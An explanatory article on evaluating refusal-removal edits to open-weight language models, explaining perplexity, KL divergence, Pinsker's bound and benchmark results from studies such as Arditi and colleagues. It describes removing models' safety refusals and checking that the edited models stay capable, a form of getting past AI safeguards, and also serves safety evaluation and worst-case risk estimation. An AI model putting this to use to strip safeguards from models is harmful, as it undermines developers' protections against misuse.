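# Measuring whether removing refusals preserved a language model's general capability: perplexity, KL divergence and their limits

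## What it means to say that capability was preserved

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. Most developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as requests for working malware, and other people then undo that training. *Refusal removal* is any change to a trained model's weights, or to its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while running), meant to stop it declining requests. People do this by training the model further or by altering its internals directly. The *original model* is the model before the change, and the *edited model* is the one after it.

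People who make or study edited models usually also claim that the edit preserved the model's *general capability*, meaning its abilities unrelated to refusal. They mean that the edited model still solves mathematics problems, writes code, recalls facts and follows instructions as well as the original did. The evidence is often a single number, a perplexity or a KL divergence, sometimes with a few test scores. Whether that number supports the claim depends on what it measures, which in turn depends on how a language model produces text.

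### How a model writes and how people grade it

A language model processes text as *tokens*, each of which may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities together are the *next-token distribution*. After "The capital of France is", a competent model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over many thousands of other tokens. *Generation with LLMs*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that software produces a whole answer by calling the model repeatedly, adding each new token to the input for the next call.

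The software also needs a rule for choosing each token. *Greedy decoding* takes the most likely one at every step, and the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* recommend it as a sensible default for trying out a model. The usual alternative is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Under greedy decoding, an edit changes the text only if it changes which token is most likely. If it lowers the leading token's probability from 0.97 to 0.80, the distribution changes considerably but the text stays the same. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the edit shifts 0.02 from the first to the second, the distribution barely changes, but the model now chooses a different token, and every later choice depends on it.

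A chat model works in the same way, although its users see a conversation. Software uses a *chat template* to turn the conversation into one sequence of tokens, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn starts and ends. Formats vary between models, even those trained from the same base, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. A tester who leaves out the template therefore gives a chat model questions in a form it seldom receives from users.

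A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers and a rule for grading. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) used three common ones to check edited models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need several steps of arithmetic, and HellaSwag has everyday scenes for which the model has to pick the most plausible continuation. According to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), the software that grades MMLU compares a single token, the letter of the chosen option, with the right letter. For HellaSwag, it compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, so the model writes nothing. GSM8K requires the model to write out its working and arrive at a number. A model could lose some of its skill at sustained writing and still pick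 letters as well as before, and only a benchmark that requires sustained writing would detect the loss.

### Two claims in one sentence

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and described an edit that disables refusal "with minimal effect on other capabilities". This is the usual form of the claim, and it combines two claims, that refusals fell and that other capabilities barely changed. Each needs different evidence, but people can easily mistake evidence that refusals fell for evidence of both.

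Testing whether refusals were removed is fairly simple. A tester sends the edited model requests that the original refused and counts how many it still refuses, often by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used such a search but acknowledged that it doesn't show whether an answer is coherent, so they added a second program that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. This only partly solves the problem, because neither check measures correctness, and an answer can be unsafe in its subject and intent even if every detail is wrong.

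If an edit damages a model so badly that it produces only incoherent text, the stock refusal phrases disappear too. The refusal count drops to zero, and the edit appears to have removed refusals completely. Less extreme cases are more likely and harder to spot. Young (2026) warns in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that a method can seem to succeed because the model avoids refusal phrases without complying, or because it complies with useless output.

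Removing refusals may conflict with preserving a model's other abilities. Young's 2025 comparison treats the two as competing objectives that an edit has to balance. If that is right, a refusal count near zero is no evidence that general capability was preserved, and is a reason to examine that capability more closely.

To say that capability was preserved is to say that the edit did no harm across a range of tasks that nobody can list in full. A clear decline on one task is enough to refute this claim, but no number of unchanged scores can prove it. An unchanged score on grade-school arithmetic is good evidence about grade-school arithmetic, some evidence about neighbouring skills, and hardly any about translating Portuguese or finding a fault in a long program. A tester who uses few questions will also often miss a real difference. Testers can reasonably defend only a narrower claim, that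 the loss on certain named tasks is no larger than a certain size.

### Different from the original, or worse than it

Suppose an edit changes how a model writes. The original model opened every answer with a friendly sentence and then worked towards the solution, while the edited model gives the solution first, in clipped phrases, and explains afterwards. All the edited model's answers are correct, so it has lost no capability. But its next-token distributions are quite different from the original's from the first token onward, so any measure of the distance between the two models will be large.

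In this example, two kinds of measure give different results. A *capability measure* is a score against an external standard of correctness, such as the share of problems that a model solves. A *distance measure* shows how far the edited model's outputs are from the original's, whether they are better or worse. Grading the clipped answers requires an answer key but no access to the original model. Their distance is calculated by comparison with the original model, without an answer key, so it doesn't show which model was right. An edited model can also lose capability while staying close to the original on average, if it goes wrong at the few tokens that a calculation depends on.

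Dutta and colleagues drew this distinction in work on compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits. They class accuracy as a capability metric and KL divergence as a distance metric. They also count perplexity, which reflects how much probability a model assigns to a given text, as a capability metric because it gauges how well the model predicts language in general. That is defensible, but perplexity does not fit the stricter definition, because a model can assign high probability to a text without solving a problem.

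An experiment has produced something close to the clipped-answer example, though by instructing models rather than editing their weights. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told models to answer telegraphically, without articles or prepositions, and compared the results with the same models' unconstrained answers. In six models without a built-in reasoning style, 51.9% of all outputs were correct but did not match the content of the model's own unconstrained answer, as judged by a separate program that checks whether each of two texts implies the other. The mismatch persisted when they compared texts of equal length.

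In the same experiment, Gemma-4-E4B appeared to gain 35.3 percentage points on science questions when it wrote tersely, but the share of its answers from which the grading software could extract a result also rose from 49% to 88%. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore did not count the gain as better reasoning. An edit that alters a model's style can raise or lower its score against an external standard simply by changing how often the grader finds the answer.

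*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) calls compression "distribution-lossless" if it keeps the model's output probabilities nearly intact and "task-lossless" if it keeps the model's benchmark scores. It notes that a compressed model can meet the task standard without meeting the distribution standard. A small distance from the original model is a reasonable goal in itself for compression, since Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement that imitates the original as closely as possible, including its faults.

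Refusal removal is meant to change the model's behaviour on requests it used to decline, so a large distance on those requests is a sign that the edit worked. People therefore measure the distance on harmless prompts, where they hope for no change. Even there, requiring sameness is stricter than the preservation claim in one way, because it counts a harmless change of style against the edited model. An average distance may also be too lenient, because it can hide a few serious errors. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) separates three things that a benchmark result mixes together: how far the next-token distributions move, how many token choices change as a result, and how those changed choices lead to changed answers. The preservation claim is about the answers. Distance measures capture the earlier stages, so inferring from them that the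 answers are preserved requires further evidence.

### Who relies on the claim

Researchers who study refusal use preserved capability as part of their argument about what causes it. Arditi and colleagues claim that a single component of a model's internal activity governs refusal, and their evidence is that refusals largely disappear when they remove it. If most other abilities disappeared too, the result would show only that a badly damaged model stops refusing.

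Developers rely on the claim that capability was preserved when they want to know what an open-weight model could do in the hands of someone who has removed its safeguards. Tests of the released model can mislead because it may refuse to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. They therefore made a version that seldom refuses, and state that it kept its capabilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. If the edit had damaged the model without anyone noticing, the developer could mistake its low scores for evidence of safety, and somebody with a gentler method could later obtain a more capable model than the one tested.

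The largest group is people who publish edited models for others to use. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. They came from at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published just one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on the same site. The two counts come from different searches and periods, and 10a Labs' total rises to 12,360 repositories when it includes repackaged copies, blends with other models, and datasets.

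10a Labs found 8,164 compressed versions of models with refusals removed, mostly made by people other than the original producers. Both the removal of refusals and the compression changed these models, so a KL divergence that the producer measured before compression does not describe them.

### What people offer as support

Perplexity and KL divergence are popular largely because they are quick to compute. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) reports that users of compressed models rely on them for the same reason, since these users may face hundreds of versions of one model and can't practically run a full set of benchmarks on each. Perplexity requires only a fixed text and the probabilities that the model assigns to it. KL divergence requires a set of harmless prompts and both the original and modified models. Many people reduce the computation further by comparing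 the models only at the first token of each answer, which is called *first-token KL*.

Young's 2025 comparison computed first-token KL on 100 harmless prompts and classed values below 0.1 as "excellent preservation". It reported KL for eight models but benchmark scores for only four, one of which had no baseline score from the original model. Young's 2026 study observes that people usually report removal tools with a keyword count of refusals and a first-token KL, and that the tools optimise these same two measures. A low KL from such a tool is therefore weaker evidence of preserved capability than the same value from an edit that wasn't tuned for it, because it is partly a result of the tuning.

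Arditi and colleagues reported more evidence than most. They ran MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks on the original and edited versions of each model, and included further tests in an appendix. They also compared the models' average loss before and after the edit, from which perplexity is calculated, on ordinary text and on text the models had written themselves. They ran the four main benchmarks without chat templates, as a public leaderboard did at the time, because they wanted relative changes rather than absolute scores. They acknowledged that they "consider each metric used flawed in various ways".

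## What perplexity shows and what it hides

To compute perplexity, software feeds an existing text to the model and records, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the *cross-entropy loss*, or simply the loss, and its unit is the *nat*, the unit of information when natural logarithms are used. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so a lower value means better prediction.

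If each word in "The cat sat down" is one token and a model gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 2.303, 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386. Their average, the loss, is 1.151 nats, and the exponential of the loss, the perplexity, is 3.16. A model that chose among 3.16 equally likely tokens at every position would get the same score. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1. Some papers report the loss and others the perplexity. A rise of 0.01 in the loss raises perplexity by about 1%.

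### Each model against a text

Even a perfect model has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that a source of text continues a certain phrase with token A 70% of the time and with token B the rest of the time. The best possible model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and its average loss is 0.611 nats. This minimum is the *entropy* of the source. A model that gives each token 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The extra 0.082 is the KL divergence from the source to the model, which is the average log-ratio of the source's probabilities to the model's, weighted by the source's. If p stands for the source's probabilities and q for the model's, the general rule is:

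−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The left side is the model's expected log-perplexity on text from this source. The first term on the right is the text's entropy, and the second is the KL divergence. For any single text the equation holds only approximately, and the approximation improves as the text gets longer.

Subtracting the original model's loss from the edited model's loss on the same text cancels the text's entropy. This leaves the KL divergence from the text to the edited model minus the KL divergence from the text to the original. Neither term compares the two models with each other. If the result is zero, the models predict this text equally well on average, but their predictions can still differ greatly, just as two towns can each be 50 kilometres from a third and 100 kilometres from each other.

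Two models can have the same perplexity on a text while predicting its tokens differently. Suppose a text has four tokens. The original model gives each one a probability of 0.5, and the edited model gives them 0.8, 0.8, 0.3125 and 0.3125. The product of the four probabilities is 0.0625 for both models, so both have a perplexity of exactly 2. If only two tokens are possible at each position, the original model splits its probability evenly between them. The KL divergence from the original to the edited model is then 0.223 nats at each of the first two positions and 0.076 at each of the last two, a mean of about 0.15. At the last two positions, the edited model gives the other possible token a probability of 0.6875, so under greedy decoding it would produce that token instead of the one in the text.

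Dutta and colleagues found the same cancellation in real models. On a Wikipedia corpus, the log-probabilities that compressed models gave each token looked like the original models' values with symmetric noise added. Noise that averages out to zero leaves perplexity unchanged, however large the noise is. When they added such noise deliberately, the generated text got worse as the noise grew. They consider random noise a good analogy for compression but aren't sure it is an accurate description. The analogy may not apply to refusal removal, since a deliberate edit need not raise probabilities as often as it lowers them.

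### A few decisive tokens among many easy ones

Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict because they complete a word, repeat a number from the question or close a bracket. The answer may depend on one or two others, such as the digit that results from a multiplication. Suppose that a solution is 500 tokens long and that an edit lowers the probability of one correct digit from 0.9 to 0.01 and changes nothing else. The edited model will now almost always get that digit wrong, but the average loss per token rises by only 4.5/500, or 0.009 nats, and perplexity rises by less than 1%.

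Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a version of this for a broad class of language models. They used a task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model can confidently copy some string at any length, then at sufficient length there is another string, different in a single bit, that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. One changed bit in a long input hardly alters what the model computes, so the model outputs the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. Averaged over thousands of positions, that one error barely affects the perplexity. If the model is completely certain when it copies the first string, its log-perplexity on the wrongly copied strings tends to zero, the best possible score, as they get longer.

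They also tried the task on Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model from Google, using a row of zeros and a row of zeros ending in a one. As the rows grew longer, the probability of copying the final one collapsed while the perplexities of the two rows converged. The curves were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end the line or its turn too early.

One remedy is to look only at the tokens that matter. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few "pivotal tokens" and checks how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those tokens. Work on long documents has taken a similar approach. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens at once, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. The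 paper attributes this to perplexity mainly reflecting the use of nearby words. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), LongPPL, a variant that scores only tokens that depend on distant context, correlates well with performance on long-document tasks.

The same survey also reports evidence in perplexity's favour. Models with lower perplexity on short texts consistently do better on short-text tasks. When researchers used several methods to extend one base model to longer texts, the resulting versions' perplexities on a set of long reports correlated with their scores on long-document tasks. This is closer to comparing an original model with an edited one, since those are also versions of the same model. But the extended versions differed mainly in how well they handled long text, and both the perplexity and the tasks measured that ability. Refusal removal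 could damage some other ability that is hardly needed to predict the chosen text.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested for this kind of mismatch in compressed models on financial tasks. Perplexity on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, ranked the models correctly on classification tasks, in which a model assigns a text to a category, but not on questions that required calculation. A model compressed with the GPTQ method had better perplexity than one compressed with the AWQ method, yet consistently did worse on the numerical questions. A third method, Wanda, left much of the classification performance intact while numerical question answering largely collapsed, so no single number could have described both results.

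### Confidence can hide a loss of accuracy

Averaging is only part of the problem. Perplexity depends on how often a model is right and also on how confident it is, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Veličković and colleagues isolate this with a simple case: yes-or-no questions, on which a model always gives its preferred answer the same probability c. If the model is right in a share a of cases, its log-perplexity is:

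−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Three imaginary models show how the formula behaves.

| Share of answers correct | Confidence in each answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.74 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| 85% | 99% | 2.01 |

The second model has the best perplexity even though it is the least accurate. The first is right more often but has low confidence, so it loses a little on every question. The third is also more accurate than the second, but it is nearly certain even when it is wrong, and the logarithm makes the penalty for confident errors large. An edit that made a model like the first more confident but less accurate could therefore improve its perplexity.

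To see how often this happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it had trained on, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 (−1 would be perfect, since lower perplexity is better). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. This was a toy task, and the copies came from ordinary training rather than from an edit, but the result suggests that perplexity is least trustworthy on material unlike the model's training data.

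### The model does not write the text

Computing perplexity uses *teacher forcing*, which scores a model token by token on a fixed text instead of text it generates. If the model would have chosen a wrong word at position 20, the software records a low probability for the correct word, then supplies that word before the model predicts position 21. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own mistakes, so a wrong figure in the second line of a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

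Errors that are rare per token can still ruin long answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of a mistake from which the model never recovers, about 37% of 1,000-token answers have no such mistake. At 0.2%, about 14% do. This is the extreme case, because models sometimes correct their mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how much errors accumulate in practice. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that a perplexity-type measure correlated almost perfectly with the average error per step (0.9997) but only weakly with a measure that includes accumulated errors (0.4003). Its example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that degenerates when it writes moderately long texts by greedy decoding. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how models continued human-written openings with how they continued their own. The models' own openings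 made the continuations worse, but the damage was limited and did not seem to grow as the text went on. Both papers predate today's chat models, which often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so neither result can settle how an edited model behaves over such lengths. Perplexity on a fixed text can't settle this either, because the software removes every error before it can spread.

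Perplexity computed on the edited model's own output can be low even when the output is bad. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that text stuck in a repeating loop has a perplexity of about 1.7, which would normally be an excellent score, because each repetition is easy to predict. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a separate model, OLMo2-13B, scored several generated passages. A passage made of repetitions and a correct but very simple one had among the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. A perplexity reported for an edited model means little unless the report also states who wrote the text.

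### The choice of text, tokenizer and template

Interpreting a perplexity value requires knowing how it was measured. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against directly comparing values between different models or datasets, but considers them comparable "to some degree" when the models share training data and vocabulary. An original model and its edited version normally share both, so comparing them is safer than most comparisons if the tester scores both on the same text in the same way.

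Perplexity is computed from the average loss per token, so it depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, with a total loss of 100 nats. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 50 tokens, the perplexity is 7.4. If the other divides it into 40, the perplexity is 12.2, although the models predict the passage equally well. An edit usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged, but published perplexities for edited models with different tokenizers can't be compared directly.

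How well a model predicts a text is also a poor guide to what it can do with that text. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) replaced the content words in a set of logic problems with nonsense words, which raised the problems' perplexity from about 10 to about 30, but perplexity still did not reliably predict performance. The experiment compared problems, not models, so it is only indirect evidence about edits, but it illustrates that predicting a question and answering it are different tasks.

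The chat template matters too, because without it some chat models predict even ordinary prose badly.

If the test text includes refusals, successfully removing a model's refusals raises its perplexity. Suppose the original model gives the first token of a 20-token refusal a probability of 0.95, and the edited model gives it 0.01. That token alone adds about 4.6 nats to the total loss, enough to raise the perplexity of the passage by about 26%. The increase shows that the edit worked, but it isn't evidence about the model's ability in mathematics or coding. A tester who wants to measure general capability has to remove refusals from the text first.

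### Loss and benchmarks in 13 edited models

Arditi and colleagues computed the loss of each of their 13 chat models, before and after the edit, on three kinds of text. The first was a sample of The Pile, a large collection of mostly scraped web text, without a chat template. The second was Alpaca, a set of instructions with written answers, for which they used each model's template and scored only the answers. For the third, they had each original model answer 100 Alpaca instructions and scored both versions on those answers. They added this test because some chat models are poor at predicting answers they did not generate.

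On The Pile, the change in loss ranged from −0.017 to +0.027 nats, and the loss fell in six of the 13 models. On Alpaca, the change ranged from −0.023 to +0.037. On the original models' own answers, the loss rose in all 13, by 0.003 to 0.068. The table shows six of the models, along with their changes in two benchmark scores.

| Model | Loss on The Pile | Loss on Alpaca | Loss on the original's own answers | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
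|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 2.921 → 2.938 | 1.779 → 1.784 | 0.284 → 0.293 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.259 → 2.277 | 1.615 → 1.631 | 0.242 → 0.278 | −2.0 | −6.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 1.944 → 1.971 | 1.740 → 1.768 | 0.147 → 0.162 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Yi 34B | 1.862 → 1.872 | 1.971 → 2.008 | 0.191 → 0.259 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.975 → 5.963 | 2.336 → 2.335 | 0.201 → 0.228 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.348 → 2.362 | 1.912 → 1.944 | 0.195 → 0.213 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

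Most of the benchmark scores support the claim that the effects are small. Across all 13 models, MMLU fell by an average of 0.5 points and GSM8K by 0.8. Arditi and colleagues also ran ARC (school science questions), WinoGrande (identifying what a pronoun refers to) and a shortened HellaSwag. They report an average drop below 1%, mostly indistinguishable from noise. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points, perhaps because its questions come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

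The main exceptions were Yi 34B, whose MMLU and WinoGrande scores dropped, and Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell by about an eighth, from 48.1 to 41.8. You could not identify Qwen 7B as the damaged model from its loss on The Pile, which rose by 0.018 nats. Qwen 1.8B's loss rose by almost as much, 0.017 nats, but its GSM8K score hardly changed. Qwen 72B had the largest rise in loss of all 13 models, and its GSM8K score went up slightly.

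Gemma 7B illustrates the problem with templates. Before the edit, its loss on The Pile was 5.975, a perplexity of about 390, while the smaller Gemma 2B had a perplexity of about 33 on the same text. The edit lowered Gemma 7B's loss slightly, but this improvement is hard to interpret because the model predicted the text so badly to begin with. On the model's own answers, where its loss was low, the edit measurably increased the loss.

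Unlike the other two losses, the loss on the original model's own answers is closer to a measure of distance between the original and edited models than to a measure of capability. When the original model generates the text, the KL divergence from the text to that model is zero, so any loss the edit adds is the KL divergence between the two models. This holds only approximately here, because Arditi and colleagues used greedy decoding instead of drawing tokens according to their probabilities, but it explains why this loss rose in every model while the other two rose in some and fell in others.

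They also tested a different edit, which removed refusals about as effectively. In Llama-3 8B, it left the loss on Alpaca unchanged at 1.912 but raised the loss on the original model's own answers from 0.195 to 0.441. In three other models, the loss on Alpaca fell while the loss on the original's own answers more than doubled. As in the four-token example, the edited models had moved a long way from the originals but predicted the test text as well as before, or better. They did not publish benchmark scores for this edit, so the size of any loss of capability is unknown.

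Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from a version of Llama-3 8B by training it further. Its loss on Alpaca fell from 1.912 to 1.626, which lowers perplexity from 6.8 to 5.1, but its loss on the other two texts rose. They suspect that the answers they trained it on resembled Alpaca's. If so, the improvement came from familiarity with a style of answer and isn't evidence of greater ability.

### Similar perplexities, different scores

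*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies refusal in 14 languages. An appendix gives WikiText perplexity and two benchmark scores, including one on ARC-C, the harder portion of ARC, for one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after refusal removal. It also includes two comparison edits of the same general type that target other parts of the model's internal activity.

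| Version of the model | Share of harmful requests refused | WikiText perplexity | MMLU | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 8.65 | 68.5 | 52.4 |
| Refusal removal | 2% | 8.71 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| First comparison edit | 100% | 9.17 | 65.8 | 49.6 |
| Second comparison edit | 55% | 9.21 | 66.0 | 32.8 |

In the first two rows, refusals almost disappear, while perplexity rises by only 0.7% and both benchmark scores stay within half a point. The comparison edits show that similar perplexities don't guarantee similar scores. Their perplexities differ by only 0.04, but their ARC-C scores differ by 16.8 points. MMLU would not have revealed this difference either, since the edit that did much worse on ARC-C did slightly better on MMLU. The table covers a single model and gives no margins of error, so it can't establish how often such gaps occur.

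### A cheap alarm

In that table, both comparison edits raised perplexity by 6% or more, compared with less than 1% for refusal removal, and both had lower benchmark scores. The larger increases were a sign of lost capability, but they did not show whether scores had dropped by three points or twenty.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is useful for catching severe damage. If an edit leaves a model unable to produce grammatical sentences, the model will usually predict other people's sentences badly too, and its perplexity on ordinary prose will rise sharply. A tester can then discard it before spending hours on benchmarks. The check works best when both versions are tested on the same refusal-free text, with the same tokenizer and a template that suits the model, and when the tester uses more than one kind of text. A large rise is then a good reason to suspect damage, though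 an unfamiliar format or a few confident errors can also cause one. If perplexity stays flat, severe damage to fluency on that kind of text is unlikely, but a loss like Qwen 7B's on grade-school arithmetic is still possible.

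## What KL divergence shows and what a small value guarantees

Perplexity compares each model with a text, so it can stay level while the two models move apart. KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951, compares the models with each other. At one position in a text, let p(v) be the probability that the original model gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that the edited model gives to it. The KL divergence from the original model to the edited one is:

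KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token's log-ratio is positive if the edited model gives it less probability than the original did, and negative if it gives it more. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The first token contributes 0.106 nats and the second −0.069, so the KL divergence is 0.037 nats.

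KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the edited model gives zero probability to a token that the original might produce. A value of zero shows only that the models match at the positions the tester compared, so two models can match exactly on a hundred requests for recipes and still differ on every request for code.

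### The order of the two models

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Suppose the original model gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.0001 and the edited model gives it 0.05, with every other token's probability reduced by the same proportion. With the original first, which is the usual order, the KL divergence is only 0.05 nats, because each token is weighted by its probability under the original model, and the nonsense token's is tiny. With the edited model first, it is 0.26 nats. If the same thing happened at every position, a 300-token answer from the edited model would contain about 15 nonsense tokens, yet the KL divergence in the usual order would still be 0.05 nats per token.

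Felicio puts the original model first in the KL divergence because the question in compression is how much a change disturbs that model's decisions. Most work on refusal removal uses the same order. In this order, the divergence rises sharply when the modified model stops doing something the original did, but it can rise only slightly when the modified model makes a new kind of error.

Some researchers use a measure that doesn't require choosing a direction. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team of how further training changes a model, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of two KL divergences, one from each model's distribution to the average of the two distributions. It is the same in both directions. It also can't exceed 0.693 nats, so a few positions with extreme values can't dominate an average. Because of this limit, its values aren't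 comparable with KL divergences.

### Three quantities under one name

People report at least three different quantities as the KL divergence of an edited model.

First-token KL, averaged over a set of harmless prompts, takes the least compute because neither model has to generate a response. Arditi and colleagues computed it on 32 harmless instructions, and both of Young's studies used 100.

A tester can also compute the KL divergence at every token of a text and average the results. This requires teacher forcing, which means giving both models the same preceding tokens at each position. Felicio measured compressed models this way. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) used the same method for models with refusals removed, over 50 tokens on each of 100 harmless prompts.

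Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory, so both papers kept only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, 100 in the refusal study and 64 in Felicio's. Felicio treated the remaining tokens as a single token with their combined probability. KL values computed from the full vocabulary were typically only 0.3% larger. If a tester drops the remaining tokens instead, the sum is no longer a KL divergence, and it can be negative if the edit has moved probability from the dropped tokens to the ones kept.

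The third quantity is the *teacher-forced log-ratio*. In Young's 2026 study, each original model answered 350 harmless prompts by greedy decoding. The original model then assigned each token in those answers a probability p, and the edited model assigned it a probability q. The log-ratio is the average of ln p − ln q over these tokens. Arditi and colleagues reported the same quantity as the rise in loss on the original model's own answers.

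The teacher-forced log-ratio uses only one token's probability at each position, so it isn't a KL divergence, which uses the whole distribution. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the edited model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding puts the first token in the text, so the log-ratio is ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41 nats. The KL divergence at the same position is +0.31 nats. An edit that makes a model more confident in the tokens the original already preferred can therefore produce a negative log-ratio while changing the distributions considerably. Young's study has 42 main edited models, plus others from additional experiments. None of the 42 had a negative average, but an average near zero can still combine positive log-ratios at some positions with negative ones at others.

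| Quantity | Positions compared | Probabilities used at each position | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token KL | The first token of each answer | The whole distribution | No |
| Token-averaged KL | Every token of a fixed text | The whole distribution | No |
| Teacher-forced log-ratio | Every token of the original's greedy answers | Only that of the token in the text | Yes |

A published value of 0.05 means little until the reader knows which of these it is.

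### When a rise in log-perplexity equals the KL divergence

The average log-ratio equals the KL divergence if the original model samples its answers from its probabilities instead of decoding greedily. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, the original model writes the first token 60% of the time, with a log-ratio of −0.405, and the second token 40% of the time, with a log-ratio of ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.386. The KL divergence is therefore 0.6 × (−0.405) + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.311 nats.

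For any original distribution p and modified distribution q, the KL divergence is the expected value of ln p(v) − ln q(v) when token v is sampled from p. Averaged over a text, this difference is the rise in log-perplexity, so on text sampled from the original model, the expected rise equals the KL divergence.

The original model has to sample from its full, unaltered distribution. Many chat systems sharpen the distribution or cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, and either change breaks the equality. The tester also needs a lot of text, because the values for single tokens vary widely around the average. With enough text, this method gives the token-averaged KL, and the tester only has to store the probability each model gave to each sampled token.

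### What a small value guarantees about one token

*Total variation* is more useful to someone who wants to know how often an answer will change than a KL divergence in nats, which has no obvious meaning in those terms. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and it equals the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the total variation between two models' distributions over a multiple-choice answer is 0.05, their probabilities for the correct letter differ by at most five percentage points.

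A result called Pinsker's inequality links the two:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible change in any probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 |
| 0.05 | 15.8 |
| 0.1 | 22.4 |
| 0.2 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 |
| 2 or more | 100 (no limit) |

A KL divergence of 0.1 nats, which many people treat as very small, allows the probability of a one-token answer to change by up to 22 percentage points. Actual changes can come close to this bound. If the original model gives the correct letter a probability of 50% and the edited model gives it 28.7%, the KL divergence is 0.1 nats and the probability has fallen by 21.3 points. The largest possible drop is smaller when the original model is more confident. From 97%, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats allows a fall to about 83%.

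The inequality also holds for averages, so a mean KL of 0.1 over a set of prompts limits the mean total variation on those prompts to 22 percentage points. The limit applies only to those prompts, so a first-token KL measured on everyday instructions gives no limit for MMLU questions. A tester could get one by computing the KL on the MMLU questions themselves.

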